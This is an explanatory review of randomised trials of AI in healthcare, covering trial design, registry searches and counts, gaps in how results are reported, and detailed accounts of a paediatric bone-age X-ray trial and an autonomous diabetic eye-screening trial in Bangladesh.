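# Randomised controlled trials of AI in healthcare: what completed trials with posted results show

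## What a randomised trial, a primary outcome and a posted result are

A randomised controlled trial is a study in which researchers assign people, clinicians, clinics or days by chance to either an intervention or a comparison group that goes without it. Doctors and regulators use such trials to learn whether a drug or device works, and researchers now also run them on artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that reads X-rays, adjusts insulin doses or talks with people about low mood. Registries list thousands of studies of medical AI, but few of these are completed randomised trials with posted results. In January 2025, Yan looked for such trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry, and found 13 completed studies with posted results (*A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees*, 2025). Seven of the 13 were randomised, and Yan counted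 three of those seven as having a statistically significant primary outcome.

The seven trials cover a voice assistant for people who take insulin, an automated system meant to make specialist clinics more productive, a voice coach for depression and anxiety, a mental health chatbot for people with chronic diseases, software that estimates children's bone age, pain care that AI helps guide, and a set of mental health apps with a recommendation feature. The three Yan lists as successes are the insulin assistant, the chatbot and the bone-age software. Yan takes the count as a sign of how hard it is to turn AI systems into care that demonstrably works. Whether seven trials support that interpretation depends largely on what the terms in the count mean.

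### Why chance assignment allows a causal conclusion

Imagine a phone program that uses AI to predict when a person with high blood pressure is about to skip a tablet, and sends a message at that moment. A study of the program follows 20 patients and counts how many have their blood pressure under control after six months. Suppose the program has no effect, and 12 of the 20 will reach control whatever happens.

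If a doctor chooses who gets the program, the doctor may well offer it to the ten patients who seem most organised, who are also the most likely to take their tablets. Eight of the 12 patients who would reach control without the program might easily end up in that group, so that 8 of 10 program users reach control against 4 of 10 of the others. A useless program then appears to double the success rate. Recruiting more patients in the same way repeats the mistake, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded traits.

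If the researchers draw the ten names from a hat, each of the 12 patients has the same chance of landing in either group, so on average six fall in each. Traits nobody recorded are also balanced on average. Any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance, and the likely size of such differences can be calculated. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance behind the standard checklist for reporting trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) consider this protection against biased selection usually the most important benefit of randomisation. The draw has to be unpredictable. They do not call a trial random if it alternates patients or assigns them by date of birth, because whoever enrols the next patient can then see which group is coming and, consciously or not, influence who goes into it.

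The care given to the other ten patients matters as much as the random draw. In many trials they receive usual care, meaning the care they would have had without the trial. This can be a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the clinic, and the same program will look better against a clinic that never follows patients up. Researchers can also give the comparison group another active treatment, or a sham version of the program that sends messages at fixed times. A sham helps with masking (also called blinding), which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who is in which group. Masking matters most where the outcome involves judgement. Patients who know that a new program is looking after them may rate their own mood as better, but this knowledge doesn't affect whether a death is counted. When patients can't be masked, the person who measures the outcome often still can be. The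 label "double blind" doesn't reliably show who was masked. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of 200 trials with that label in which the authors, when asked, described 18 different combinations of who had been unaware.

Randomising individual patients sometimes makes no sense. A nurse who sees the program's warnings about one patient may start to treat the next one differently, and the comparison group then gets some of the intervention. Cluster randomisation avoids this by assigning whole clinics, or whole clinic days, to one condition or the other. But patients of one clinic share staff, a neighbourhood and habits, so 200 patients from four clinics provide less information than 200 patients drawn one by one. Hopewell and colleagues report a review of 1,122 randomised trials indexed in 2012, of which only 31 used cluster randomisation.

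Researchers can also easily lose the benefit of the draw afterwards if they leave out people who stop using the program. Suppose three of the ten people with the program stop opening it after a week, and two of those three are the ones whose blood pressure stays high. Counting everyone, 8 of 10 reached control, but counting only those who kept going, 7 of 7 did. To avoid this, researchers can use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group the draw put them in, whether or not they used the program. This is harder when people drop out and leave no final measurement, as more than a tenth of participants do in many trials. Researchers must then estimate the missing values or leave them out, and either choice can bias the result, particularly if more people drop out of one group than the other.

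### Reading a result

Before a trial starts, its designers name a primary outcome, the measure that matters most and the one on which they base the size of the trial. Other measures are secondary outcomes. Naming the primary outcome early is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever measure happens to come out positive. If a useless program faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one comes out positive is about 64%. Trialists do not always keep to the outcome they named. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their original protocols, which found that 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

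Researchers usually report a p-value to judge the primary outcome. In the blood pressure example, suppose the draw was fair and 8 of 10 patients reached control in one group and 4 of 10 in the other. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 patients into two groups of ten. If the program does nothing, the same 12 patients reach control however they are split, and 31,372 of the splits produce a gap of at least four patients in either direction. The p-value is that share of the splits, 0.17. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not.

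A p-value is calculated by assuming that the program has no effect, so a p-value of 0.17 does not mean there is a 17% chance that this is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including physicians and statisticians, and found such misreadings widespread in every group. One common error was mistaking statistical significance for practical importance.

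A confidence interval is harder to misread in that way because it is in the units of the outcome. It gives the range of effects compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. The 95% describes the method, which over many similar studies would produce intervals containing the true effect about 95 times in 100. Here are the invented program's results in the trial of 20 and in another invented trial of 40,000.

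| | Control with the program | Control with usual care | Difference (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patients | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 40 points (−2 to 67) | 0.17 |
| 40,000 patients | 12,200 of 20,000 (61%) | 12,000 of 20,000 (60%) | 1 point (0.04 to 1.96) | 0.04 |

Only the large trial's result is statistically significant. It is good evidence of a benefit so small that a clinic might reasonably decline to pay for it, since 100 people would have to receive six months of messages for one more of them to reach control. The small trial's result is compatible with anything from slight harm to a very large gain. If the program raised control from 40% to 80%, a trial of 20 patients would reach significance only about one time in four. This probability is the trial's power, and designers commonly aim for 80% or 90%. With 80% power, detecting a rise from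 40% to 80% takes between 50 and 60 patients, while detecting a rise from 60% to 61% takes about 75,000. A non-significant result in a small trial may therefore mean that the tool failed or that the trial was too small to detect a benefit, and the confidence interval is needed to judge which is likelier.

Most trials test for superiority, meaning whether the new intervention is better than the comparison. A developer may instead hope to show that software can take over a task without making care worse. Suppose a clinic has a nurse telephone every patient and wants a program to replace the calls. A non-inferiority trial sets a margin in advance, say five percentage points, and tests whether the program could plausibly be worse than the nurse by more than that. If the share of patients whose condition is under control is one point lower with the program, and the confidence interval runs from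 four points lower to two points higher, the program passes. If the interval runs from eight points lower to six points higher, the program fails, even though the difference is not statistically significant. Failing to find a difference does not show that any difference is small. The choice of margin is also a judgement, and a wide margin makes the test easier to pass.

### What a registry record contains

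The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, an online registry of trials around the world, according to University of Iowa Health Care's glossary. Each study has a record with an identifier made up of the letters NCT and eight digits. The sponsor or lead investigator fills in the record, ideally before the study begins, with the condition, intervention, design, eligibility criteria and planned outcome measures. Library staff check submissions for apparent errors and inconsistencies but do not verify scientific validity, according to the registry's *Glossary Terms* (2023). A record is therefore the sponsor's account of the study, but outsiders can use its dates to compare the outcome a team planned to measure with the one it later reported.

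Three labels do most of the work when someone searches the registry, and each promises less than it seems to.

"Interventional" means that the protocol determined who received what, whereas researchers in an observational study follow people whose care they do not assign. An interventional study need not be randomised or even have a comparison group. The registry uses "single group assignment" for studies in which everyone gets the same intervention, more often called single-arm studies. If all 20 patients had received the blood pressure program and 12 had reached control, the study would still be interventional, but without a comparison group nobody could tell how much the program had contributed.

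"Completed" means that the study ended normally and the last participant has made the last visit, whether or not the intervention worked. Studies that stopped early are labelled "terminated". An oversight committee may recommend stopping a trial because the intervention is not working, so a search limited to completed studies can miss some failures.

"Has results" means that the trial's record contains summary tables showing how many people started and finished, their characteristics at the start, the outcome measures, and the adverse events. These posted results are separate from any journal article, so a trial published in a leading journal may have none, and a trial with full tables in the registry may have no article. US law requires some trials to post results, generally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, though a sponsor seeking approval for a new drug or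 device can delay this by up to two years. Many other trials are not required to post them. The results database opened in September 2008, so older studies rarely appear in it.

### What counts as AI

The registry has no official test for what counts as AI, and the meaning of the term has changed. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) gives the example of MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that worked entirely from rules experts had written by hand. MYCIN was at the frontier of AI in its day, but much software of that kind later became so ordinary that people stopped calling it AI.

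The medical trial literature uses the term "AI" broadly. It covers programs with fixed rules behind a voice interface. For example, a patient tells a smart speaker this morning's blood sugar, and the program looks up the next insulin dose in a table that a clinician has approved. Only the speech recognition in such a program learned from data. In deep learning, a layered network learns from many labelled examples, such as X-rays with a specialist's reading attached, and no one writes down the rules it ends up applying. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and compose their own replies, have appeared in trials more recently. Chatbots can belong to any of these types, and a patient typing to one may have no way of knowing whether a person wrote its answers in advance.

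The number of AI trials depends on what an analyst includes. Rokach searched with a long list of terms, some as loose as "model" and "algorithm", then had language models sort the hits, with a manual check of the doubtful ones. This procedure misses drugs that AI helped design if the trial's record doesn't mention AI, such as rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a scarring lung disease. But it includes closed-loop insulin delivery, in which a device reads blood sugar and adjusts the dose by itself, a technology that grew out of three decades of control engineering. These trials make up 125 of the 184 that Rokach places in the most autonomous class. Classifying insulin pump controllers as engineering rather than AI would remove about two thirds of that class.

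With only seven trials, the effect is even larger. Excluding one successful trial because its program merely followed rules would change the share of successful trials from three out of seven to two out of six.

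## How many AI trials are registered, completed and reported

Yan narrowed the registry to seven trials using a search phrase, four filters and a check by hand. Some of these steps removed studies that could not have shown whether an AI tool works, but others removed trials that belonged in the count. Researchers who searched the same registry in other ways found many more trials.

### Yan's search, filter by filter

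ClinicalTrials.gov's search form has separate boxes for the condition a study addresses and the intervention it tests. Yan typed "Artificial Intelligence" into the condition box, but AI is not a disease, and sponsors have little reason to list it as one. The record of a program like the blood pressure one described earlier would most likely list hypertension as the condition and the program as the intervention.

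The search boxes cover more than their labels suggest. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials*, used the intervention box, which also searches a study's titles and keywords. The condition box presumably searches titles too, because Yan's search returned an insulin trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Yan's search would still have missed a record that used only "machine learning" or "chatbot". Woolley and colleagues tried 16 terms and counted the records that only one term retrieved. Of the 5,828 records they collected, 2,759 matched a single term other than "artificial intelligence", including 784 for "machine learning" and 197 for "chatbot". Yan's phrase would therefore have missed at least 47% of these records even in the intervention box, which is more suitable. Not all of the missed records are AI trials, since 1,054 of the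 2,759 matched only the letters "AI", which also stand for aromatase inhibitor, a type of breast cancer drug.

Yan then kept only completed, interventional studies with posted results and a statistical analysis plan, and set no limit on when they finished. The "completed" filter depends on sponsors keeping their records up to date. Maru, Matthias and colleagues (2024), in *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 842 completed studies among 3,106 that started between 2010 and 2023. Another 475 had the status "unknown", which usually means that the sponsor has stopped updating the record. Some of those have surely finished. The interventional filter is easier to defend because it removes about half of all AI studies in the registry but none of the randomised trials Yan wanted.

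The last filter keeps only trials with a posted statistical analysis plan. The plan sets out how researchers will analyse their data, such as which test they will apply to the primary outcome, and readers can use it to check whether the researchers followed it. LexBlog's *Compliance deadlines for new ClinicalTrials.gov requirements explained* (2016) says that US rules require sponsors who must post results to attach the plan and the trial's protocol. The regulation took effect on 18 January 2017, according to the registry's summary, *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*. Trials that finished earlier can have full result tables but no plan, and the filter excludes them.

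That left 13 studies. Yan excluded six that had no control group or no random assignment, leaving the seven. Yan's paper identifies the seven by their journal articles and does not name the other six. The article cited for the voice coach is a secondary analysis of how patients' use of the coach in a pilot trial related to their improvement, so it isn't the natural place to look for the trial's primary outcome.

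*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) counted 23 completed randomised trials that had posted results within three years of finishing, using a copy of the registry downloaded in February 2024. Yan, searching almost a year later, found seven. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 23 may include trials that lack an analysis plan or used AI only as a research method. Even so, Yan's seven are probably a minority of the randomised AI trials that had posted results by then. They are not a random sample, so we can infer little about the rest from their success rate of three in seven.

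Yan also searched for completed phase III trials in adults with posted results and study documents. Phase III trials are the large late-stage trials that usually come before a drug's approval. The search found 380 from January 2022 to January 2023, compared with 13 AI studies from all years. The gap is partly due to AI's small share of medical research and partly due to the condition box.

### Larger counts, and why they differ

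Other teams have counted all the AI studies in the registry. *Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials in the Field of Healthcare* reported 1,725 up to March 2022. In *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the intervention field of ClinicalTrials.gov and of the EU's trial register and found 3,710 studies registered before the end of 2023. Rokach counted 8,532 up to the end of April 2026.

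| Count | Period covered | Search and filters | Studies registered | Completed | With posted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials* | Up to March 2022 | AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov | 1,725 | not given | not given |
| Maru and colleagues (2024) | Started 2010–2023 | 26 terms in titles, summaries, descriptions, interventions, primary outcomes and keywords; any design; hand check | 3,106 | 842 | 47 |
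| He and colleagues | Registered by end of 2023 | AI terms in the intervention field, US and EU registers; any design | 3,710 | 1,106 | 101 |
| Yan | January 2025, all years | "Artificial Intelligence" in the condition field; interventional, with analysis plan | not given | 13 | 13, of which 7 randomised |
| Woolley and colleagues | Up to 1 April 2026 | 16 terms in the intervention search; any design | 5,828 (4,870 after screening) | not given | not given |
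| Rokach | Up to end of April 2026 | Long word list including "model" and "algorithm", then language models and a manual check; any design | 8,532 | not given | not given |

The last two rows describe the same registry in the same month, yet one total is three quarters larger than the other. Woolley and colleagues searched only the fields that an intervention search covers. They then had a language model, GPT-5.5, read every record, and it judged that 958 made no real use of AI. In a sample of 100 records, the model and the human reviewers each identified 14 such studies and agreed on 13. Rokach searched more widely and also kept studies that use AI only to help analyse the data, not in the treatment. Someone asking whether AI tools help patients would exclude those studies.

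Of the 8,532 studies on Rokach's list, 50.8% are interventional and 30.5%, or roughly 2,600, are randomised. In 3,259 studies researchers are testing software on existing data, and in 1,802 more the software runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. These two groups make up 59% of the list, and none of their studies can show a benefit to patients. The randomised share fell from about 33% in 2018–2019 to 26% in 2021–2023, then rose to about 34% in 2025. Rokach attributes part of the fall to the pandemic.

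Neither of the 2026 totals shows how many studies would pass Yan's filters today. If the share with posted results were the same as in He and colleagues' sample (101 of 3,710), Rokach's list would contain about 230 studies with results. The real number may well be lower, because Rokach's definition is broader and 40% of the listed studies are still under way or have not started. A repeat of Yan's search would find only a fraction of the studies with results.

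### From completion to a public result

Of the 1,106 completed studies that He and colleagues found, 101 (about 9%) had posted results. They also found journal articles for 380 studies, which they report as 34% of the completed ones. That percentage is probably too high, because they looked for articles on all 3,710 registered studies, including unfinished ones. Only 26 studies had both posted results and an article.

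These proportions include recently finished studies, which may not have had time to report. To account for this, Maru and colleagues (2025) took the studies that finished before 2021 and counted how many had made results public within three years, in the registry or in a journal. The figures below come from the corrected version of their article.

| AI studies completed before 2021 | Number | Posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | Published in a journal | Either |
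|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 316 | 22 (7.0%) | 52 (16.5%) | 65 (20.6%) |
| Interventional trials | 136 | 15 (11.0%) | 34 (25.0%) | 41 (30.1%) |
| Randomised trials | 74 | 9 (12.2%) | 23 (31.1%) | 27 (36.5%) |

After three years, almost two thirds of the randomised trials had no public results that this method could detect. Maru and colleagues counted an article only if it mentioned AI and gave the study's registration number in its title, abstract or registration field, so they would have missed articles that left the number out or put it elsewhere. Including preprints (articles posted online before journal review) would add few results. Among all 842 completed studies, they found only eight with results available solely as a preprint.

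Medical trials in general also have a poor reporting record, though rates vary between groups of trials. Earlier studies found that 61% of cancer trials reported results within two years, and 46% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did so within 30 months. The figure was 36% within two years at US academic medical centres and 31% within three years at one Spanish hospital. The rate for AI trials, 30% within three years, is slightly below this range.

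There are some signs that publication is improving. Of the AI studies that finished in 2018, 9% had an article within three years, compared with 22% of those that finished in 2020. The median time to publication also fell from 723 days to 385, partly because later studies had less time to produce late articles. By February 2024, studies from 2018 had had more than five years to publish, and those from 2020 little more than three. The share of studies with results posted in the registry stayed at about 7% for each completion year from 2018 to 2020.

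### Who has to post results

Since 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want to publish in its members' journals. This gives nearly every ambitious research team a reason to create a record, but no reason to fill in the result tables years later.

The duty to post results comes mainly from a US law, Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which applies to "applicable clinical trials". The type of sponsor and the source of funding make no difference, according to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For devices, the Act covers studies that compare a device with a control and measure health outcomes, but it exempts small feasibility studies. The trial also needs a tie to the United States, such as an American site. UCSF, the University of California's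 medical campus in San Francisco, tells its researchers that they must also post results if the trial is funded by the NIH or by another funder that requires posting.

Software falls under the Act if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device, as it normally does with programs that diagnose from X-rays. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including general wellness apps, administrative tools and some programs that advise clinicians and let them check the reasons for the advice. The Act may therefore not require the developer of a chatbot for everyday stress to register a trial or report its results, even if the trial is large and randomised.

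Sponsors of trials covered by the Act can report results after the usual one-year deadline while they seek approval for a product, including approval of a new use for one already on the market, according to the National Library of Medicine. The Department of Health and Human Services wrote the 2017 regulation to clarify and expand the requirements, and it also requires results for products that the FDA has not approved or cleared, according to LexBlog. Without that requirement, AI tools that failed in trials and never reached the market would be the easiest to leave unreported. The Act allows daily fines, and federal agencies can withhold grant money from researchers who don't comply.

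Few AI studies come under these rules. In the 2024 count by Maru and colleagues, 235 of 3,106 studies (7.6%) involved an FDA-regulated product. The rules do seem to make a difference among completed studies. Maru and colleagues' 2025 article reports that 14 of 59 FDA-regulated studies (24%) posted results within three years, compared with 32 of 783 others (4%). The remaining 45 regulated studies did not necessarily break the law, since some were observational, some had only just finished and some may have had permission to delay posting. Most of the posted results came from studies not marked as FDA-regulated, and NIH funding or an employer's policy may explain some of those.

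Posting of results also varied by region, with results posted within three years for 33 of 235 completed studies in North America and 3 of 299 in Europe. European researchers published articles at nearly the same rate as North American ones (14% against 16%), so the gap in posted results was not simply due to European researchers being less willing to report.

He and colleagues want the principles of the 2007 Act extended to AI trials, so that teams must register trials beforehand and report participants, outcomes and adverse events. This would close the gap for wellness chatbots tested in the United States. It would do little elsewhere, and North America accounts for only 27% of the studies that Rokach counted, compared with 33% for Western Europe. The lack of a legal duty is also only one reason that results go unreported. Maru and colleagues suggest that much AI research has been exploratory,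 and that teams may see such work as hard to publish. That doesn't explain why result tables on the registry are empty, because the registry accepts results of any kind.

### When the registry and the journal disagree

He and colleagues compared the registry results with the published articles for the 26 trials that had both, which had produced 28 articles. They made nine comparisons for each article, covering the number of participants and how they were grouped, the primary outcomes, the secondary outcomes and the adverse events. They counted an article as in "complete agreement" with the registry only if there was no difference in any of the nine comparisons, and none of the 28 articles met that standard. The test is strict, since an article fails if a single secondary outcome appears in one place and not the other.

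The other headline figure from He and colleagues is that 53.6% of articles reported selectively, meaning they gave fewer outcomes than the registry did. Fifteen of the 28 articles (53.6%) were selective about secondary outcomes, and the same number were selective about adverse events. Only two were selective about the number of primary outcomes, while four were complementary, meaning they gave more than the registry did.

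The outcomes counted as selectively reported were not necessarily concealed. Registry result tables are supposed to cover every planned outcome, while journal articles have word limits, and teams often save secondary outcomes for a second article. The registry records contained 309 outcomes and the articles 110. He and colleagues acknowledge that they counted any outcome still unpublished when their search ended as selectively reported, so an article that came out later would have changed the score.

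Differences in the primary outcome are more worrying. The size of the effect differed between registry and journal in six of the 28 pairs, and He and colleagues could not compare it in another nine because data were missing. They also classed the direction of the effect as significantly better than the comparison group, significantly worse, or not significantly different. The direction differed in two of the 19 pairs they could compare. A count like Yan's depends entirely on which trials had a significant primary outcome. If one trial in ten changes class between registry and journal, a set of seven could easily include one that does. Nineteen pairs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but the risk is reason enough to check each trial in both places.

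The evidence that articles understate adverse events is thinner than the study's description of the problem as alarming suggests. Adverse event rates could be compared in only seven pairs, and they differed in five. The other 21 pairs lacked the information, so readers will often find no usable figure for whether these tools harmed anyone.

Other medical trials have the same problems. The 2015 review *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* covered 27 earlier studies of medical trials and found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the registered and the published primary outcome. People who summarise the evidence rarely notice such discrepancies because they seldom check the registry. A study by He and colleagues found that 96% of systematic reviews and meta-analyses of medical AI used only databases of publications.

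### What the articles leave out

An article can match its registry record and still omit what another team would need to repeat the trial. The main remedy available is CONSORT-AI, which an international group published in September 2020. It adds 14 items to the 37 in the standard CONSORT checklist then in force. Authors should state, for example, which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor-quality input, how they looked for the software's errors, and whether others can access the tool or its code.

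Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median article satisfied 90% of the guideline's items, but only 20% of articles satisfied the item on the algorithm's version, and 42% the item on access to the tool or code. Only ten of the 65 mentioned using CONSORT-AI. Those ten satisfied a median of 96% of items, against 84% for articles that named no reporting guideline, although careful authors may be more likely to use a checklist. By May 2023, only two of the 52 journals that published the trials required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist.

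A newer review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), found much poorer reporting. It examined 74 articles on 73 trials of generative AI, meaning systems that compose new text or images. All but one of the articles dealt with large language models. A review in late 2024 had found only five published trials of such models, so the field has grown quickly. The two reviews compare as follows on some of the AI-specific items.

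| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the tool or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Analysis of the software's errors | 77% | 36% |
| How the tool fitted into the trial setting | 98% | 28% |
| People's part in handling the input, and the skill they needed | 97% | 34% |
| Handling of poor-quality or missing input | 63% | 0% |

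Some of this difference must come from the scoring, so it doesn't establish that standards collapsed. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied if it did not apply to the trial. Ko and colleagues left such cases out, and they broke each item into several questions and gave credit only if the article answered all of them. The table can't show how much these choices affected the results. The stricter scoring made almost no difference for the items on the version of the algorithm and access to the tool, so these two gaps look the most reliable. Another review, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found missing information on input data, errors and access in both 19 published trials and 21 trial protocols. The gaps in the protocols suggest that the omissions often begin at the planning stage.

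The version matters a good deal for a language model that researchers access over the internet, because the company that runs it can change it during a trial. Patients who join in September may then use different software from those who joined in March, under the same name.

Ko and colleagues also argue that the checklist fits these systems badly. It was designed for software that takes a defined input, such as a scan, and returns a defined output. "Poor-quality input" is much easier to define for an X-ray than for a patient's message, which may partly explain why no article fully covered that item. The checklist also omits the system prompt, which is the standing instructions developers give a model, and the settings that control how variable the model's answers are. Only nine of the 74 articles cited CONSORT-AI, and even those had the major technical gaps.

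## Trials of AI that reads medical images

Two of the seven trials tested software that reads medical images. In one, radiologists at six American centres estimated children's bone age with or without a program's suggestion. In the other, a program at a crowded eye clinic in Bangladesh decided which people with diabetes needed to see a specialist. Both trials had a statistically significant primary outcome, although Yan lists only the bone-age trial as a success. Neither measured whether patients became healthier. Larger or better-known trials missing from Yan's list come a little closer to measuring this.

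### Bone age from hand X-rays

Children's bones mature in a fairly regular order, so a radiologist can estimate a child's skeletal maturity, or bone age, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of reference images. Doctors use bone age when they treat scoliosis and several growth disorders. Estimating it suits software because the answer is a single number. David Rubin, a radiologist who wrote an editorial about the trial, called the task an "ideal" application, according to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*.

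David Eng of Stanford University and colleagues trained a deep-learning program on nearly 13,000 hand X-rays and tested it in six US radiology departments in 2018 and 2019. They randomly assigned each X-ray examination to be read with the program or as usual. In the AI group, the radiologist saw the program's estimate during normal work and could accept or change it. The 93 radiologists read 792 examinations with the program and 739 without it.

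The trial randomised X-rays rather than radiologists, so the same radiologist could read some with the program's help and others without it. This makes it unlikely that the better readers all ended up in one group. However, a radiologist who learned something from the program's estimates would also apply it to the unaided readings, which would make the program look less useful than it is.

The primary outcome was the difference between the bone age in the radiologist's signed report and the average estimate of four radiologists who read the same X-ray without the program.

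| | Without AI (739 examinations) | With AI (792 examinations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (primary outcome) | 5.95 months | 5.36 months | 0.04 |
| Error of more than 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% | 0.02 |
| Error of more than 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds | 0.001 |

The average error fell by 0.59 months, or about 18 days. *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) reports Rubin's view that a gain of this size is unlikely to matter to patients. The fall in large errors looks more useful, because an error of a year seems likelier to change a treatment decision than one of 18 days. Roughly one examination in 27 moved from more than a year off to less than a year off. But the trial did not follow treatment decisions, and large errors were not its primary outcome. The software also saved time, but a department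 would have to read 90 X-rays to gain an hour. Rubin doubted that practices with only a few of these examinations a day could justify buying it.

Error fell at five of the six centres and rose at the sixth. Radiologists at the sixth centre were more accurate than those at the other five, and they more often changed an accurate estimate from the program to a less accurate one.

Two X-rays from the comparison group show that accepting the program's number could have either reduced or increased a radiologist's error. In the first, the program put a girl's bone age at 46 months, the radiologist at 69 and the panel at 41, so seeing and accepting the program's number would have cut the error from 28 months to 5. In the second, the program put a boy's bone age at 126 months, the radiologist at 105 and the panel at 100.5, so accepting the program's number would have raised the error from 4.5 months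 to 25.5. The benefit of the software therefore depends on whether radiologists can tell these cases apart, and on how accurate they are without it. However, this explanation is a guess made after the fact, since only one centre went the other way, and six centres are too few to establish which kind of department would benefit.

Rubin raised the deeper problem that the trial judged radiologists against other radiologists. The program learned to predict what radiologists would write. If radiologists tend to overestimate bone age in some children, the program will make the same mistake and the trial will score it as correct. The trial would also score a program as wrong for coming closer to the truth than the panel. The design may also favour the program a little, because shifting an estimate toward the typical radiologist's predicted answer tends to bring it nearer the average of four radiologists,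 whether or not that average is right.

The trial's results appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov on 26 October 2020, eleven months before the journal article, according to Syfrah (2018), a website that republishes the registry's records. The record gives an enrolment of 1,903, but the two groups in the article add up to 1,531. Some of the missing 372 may be examinations that broke the entry rules. Stanford University's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment* excludes examinations with more than one X-ray and those that a trainee had already read. If the team removed examinations after randomisation, and did so unevenly between the groups, the comparison would lose some of its protection against bias. The gap is nearly a fifth of the enrolment, which is a lot for a result with a p-value of 0.04.

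Nobody in this trial was masked, but a newer trial uses a sham program. According to the trial record reproduced in Syfrah (2025), radiologists estimate bone age with either the real program or a fake one, and the outcome is again the average error. The fake estimates separate the effect of the program's information from the effect of seeing any number on the screen, which might make radiologists read faster or think twice. But they could also make the comparison group's readings less accurate, which would make the real program look better than it is. The result will be hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they produced the fake numbers.

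### An eye clinic with more patients than it can see

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before a person notices. The software in the Bangladeshi trial looks for this damage. An operator with brief training photographs each eye, and within a minute the program returns one of three results: disease present, see a specialist; no disease, test again in 12 months; or image not good enough. No doctor checks the result. The FDA authorised the program, first sold as IDx-DR and now as LumineticsCore, in 2018 after an accuracy study with no comparison group.

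*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of whether a program that reads eye photographs on its own lets a clinic see more people. The trial ran from March to July 2022 at the Deep Eye Care Foundation, a non-profit hospital in Rangpur. Clinic days were the clusters and were randomly assigned, 51 to AI and 54 to control. On all of these days, eligible patients had their eyes photographed and the program read the images. On control days, they all then saw a retina specialist, whatever the program had found. On AI days, patients with a clear result finished their visit without seeing a specialist.

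The primary outcome was the number of completed visits by people with diabetes per hour of specialist time. It was 1.59 on AI days (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.80) and 1.14 on control days (1.02 to 1.25), an increase of 40% (p < 0.001).

#### Why the clinic had to be overloaded

Most clinics in rich countries book patients into fixed slots. If an AI program cleared a quarter of the morning's patients in such a clinic, the specialist would finish early and the number of visits would stay the same. If the booking staff added slots on AI days, the trial would measure their guess about how much time the program saves. *Why healthcare productivity impacts health equity*, a post by the trial team, explains that the team therefore wanted a clinic where patients come without appointments and in greater numbers than the doctors can see. Someone is then always waiting when a place opens up.

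The team's model comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. It assumes that demand far exceeds the clinic's capacity, so the number of completed visits depends only on capacity. The number of visits the program can add depends on α, the share of patients who are eligible for it, and γ, the share of eligible patients who still need a specialist after the program has read their photographs. The share of patients who finish without a specialist is therefore α(1 − γ). If specialists keep completing s visits an hour, the clinic completes s ÷ (1 − α(1 − γ)) visits per specialist hour.

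On AI days, 494 of the 1,189 people with diabetes were eligible (α = 0.42). The program cleared 331 of them and sent 163 to a specialist (γ = 0.33), so 28% of all the people with diabetes finished with the program alone. Specialists saw 1.12 people with diabetes an hour, so the formula gives 1.12 ÷ (1 − 0.28), or about 1.56 an hour. The article reports 1.59, probably because it averages the rates of individual days instead of dividing the totals.

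| People with diabetes | Control days | AI days |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist hours | 819 | 763 |
| Visits with a specialist | 920 | 858 |
| Visits completed by the program alone | 0 | 331 |
| Specialist visits per hour | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| All completed visits per hour | 1.12 | 1.56 |

Specialists worked at the same pace on days with and without AI, so the whole gain came from the 331 visits that the program completed alone. Much of the result follows from the definition of the outcome, since each of those visits added to the visit count without adding specialist hours. The main finding is that specialists kept up their pace on AI days despite seeing a harder mix of patients, because the program had sent many of the healthy ones home. If they had slowed down enough, the gain would have disappeared.

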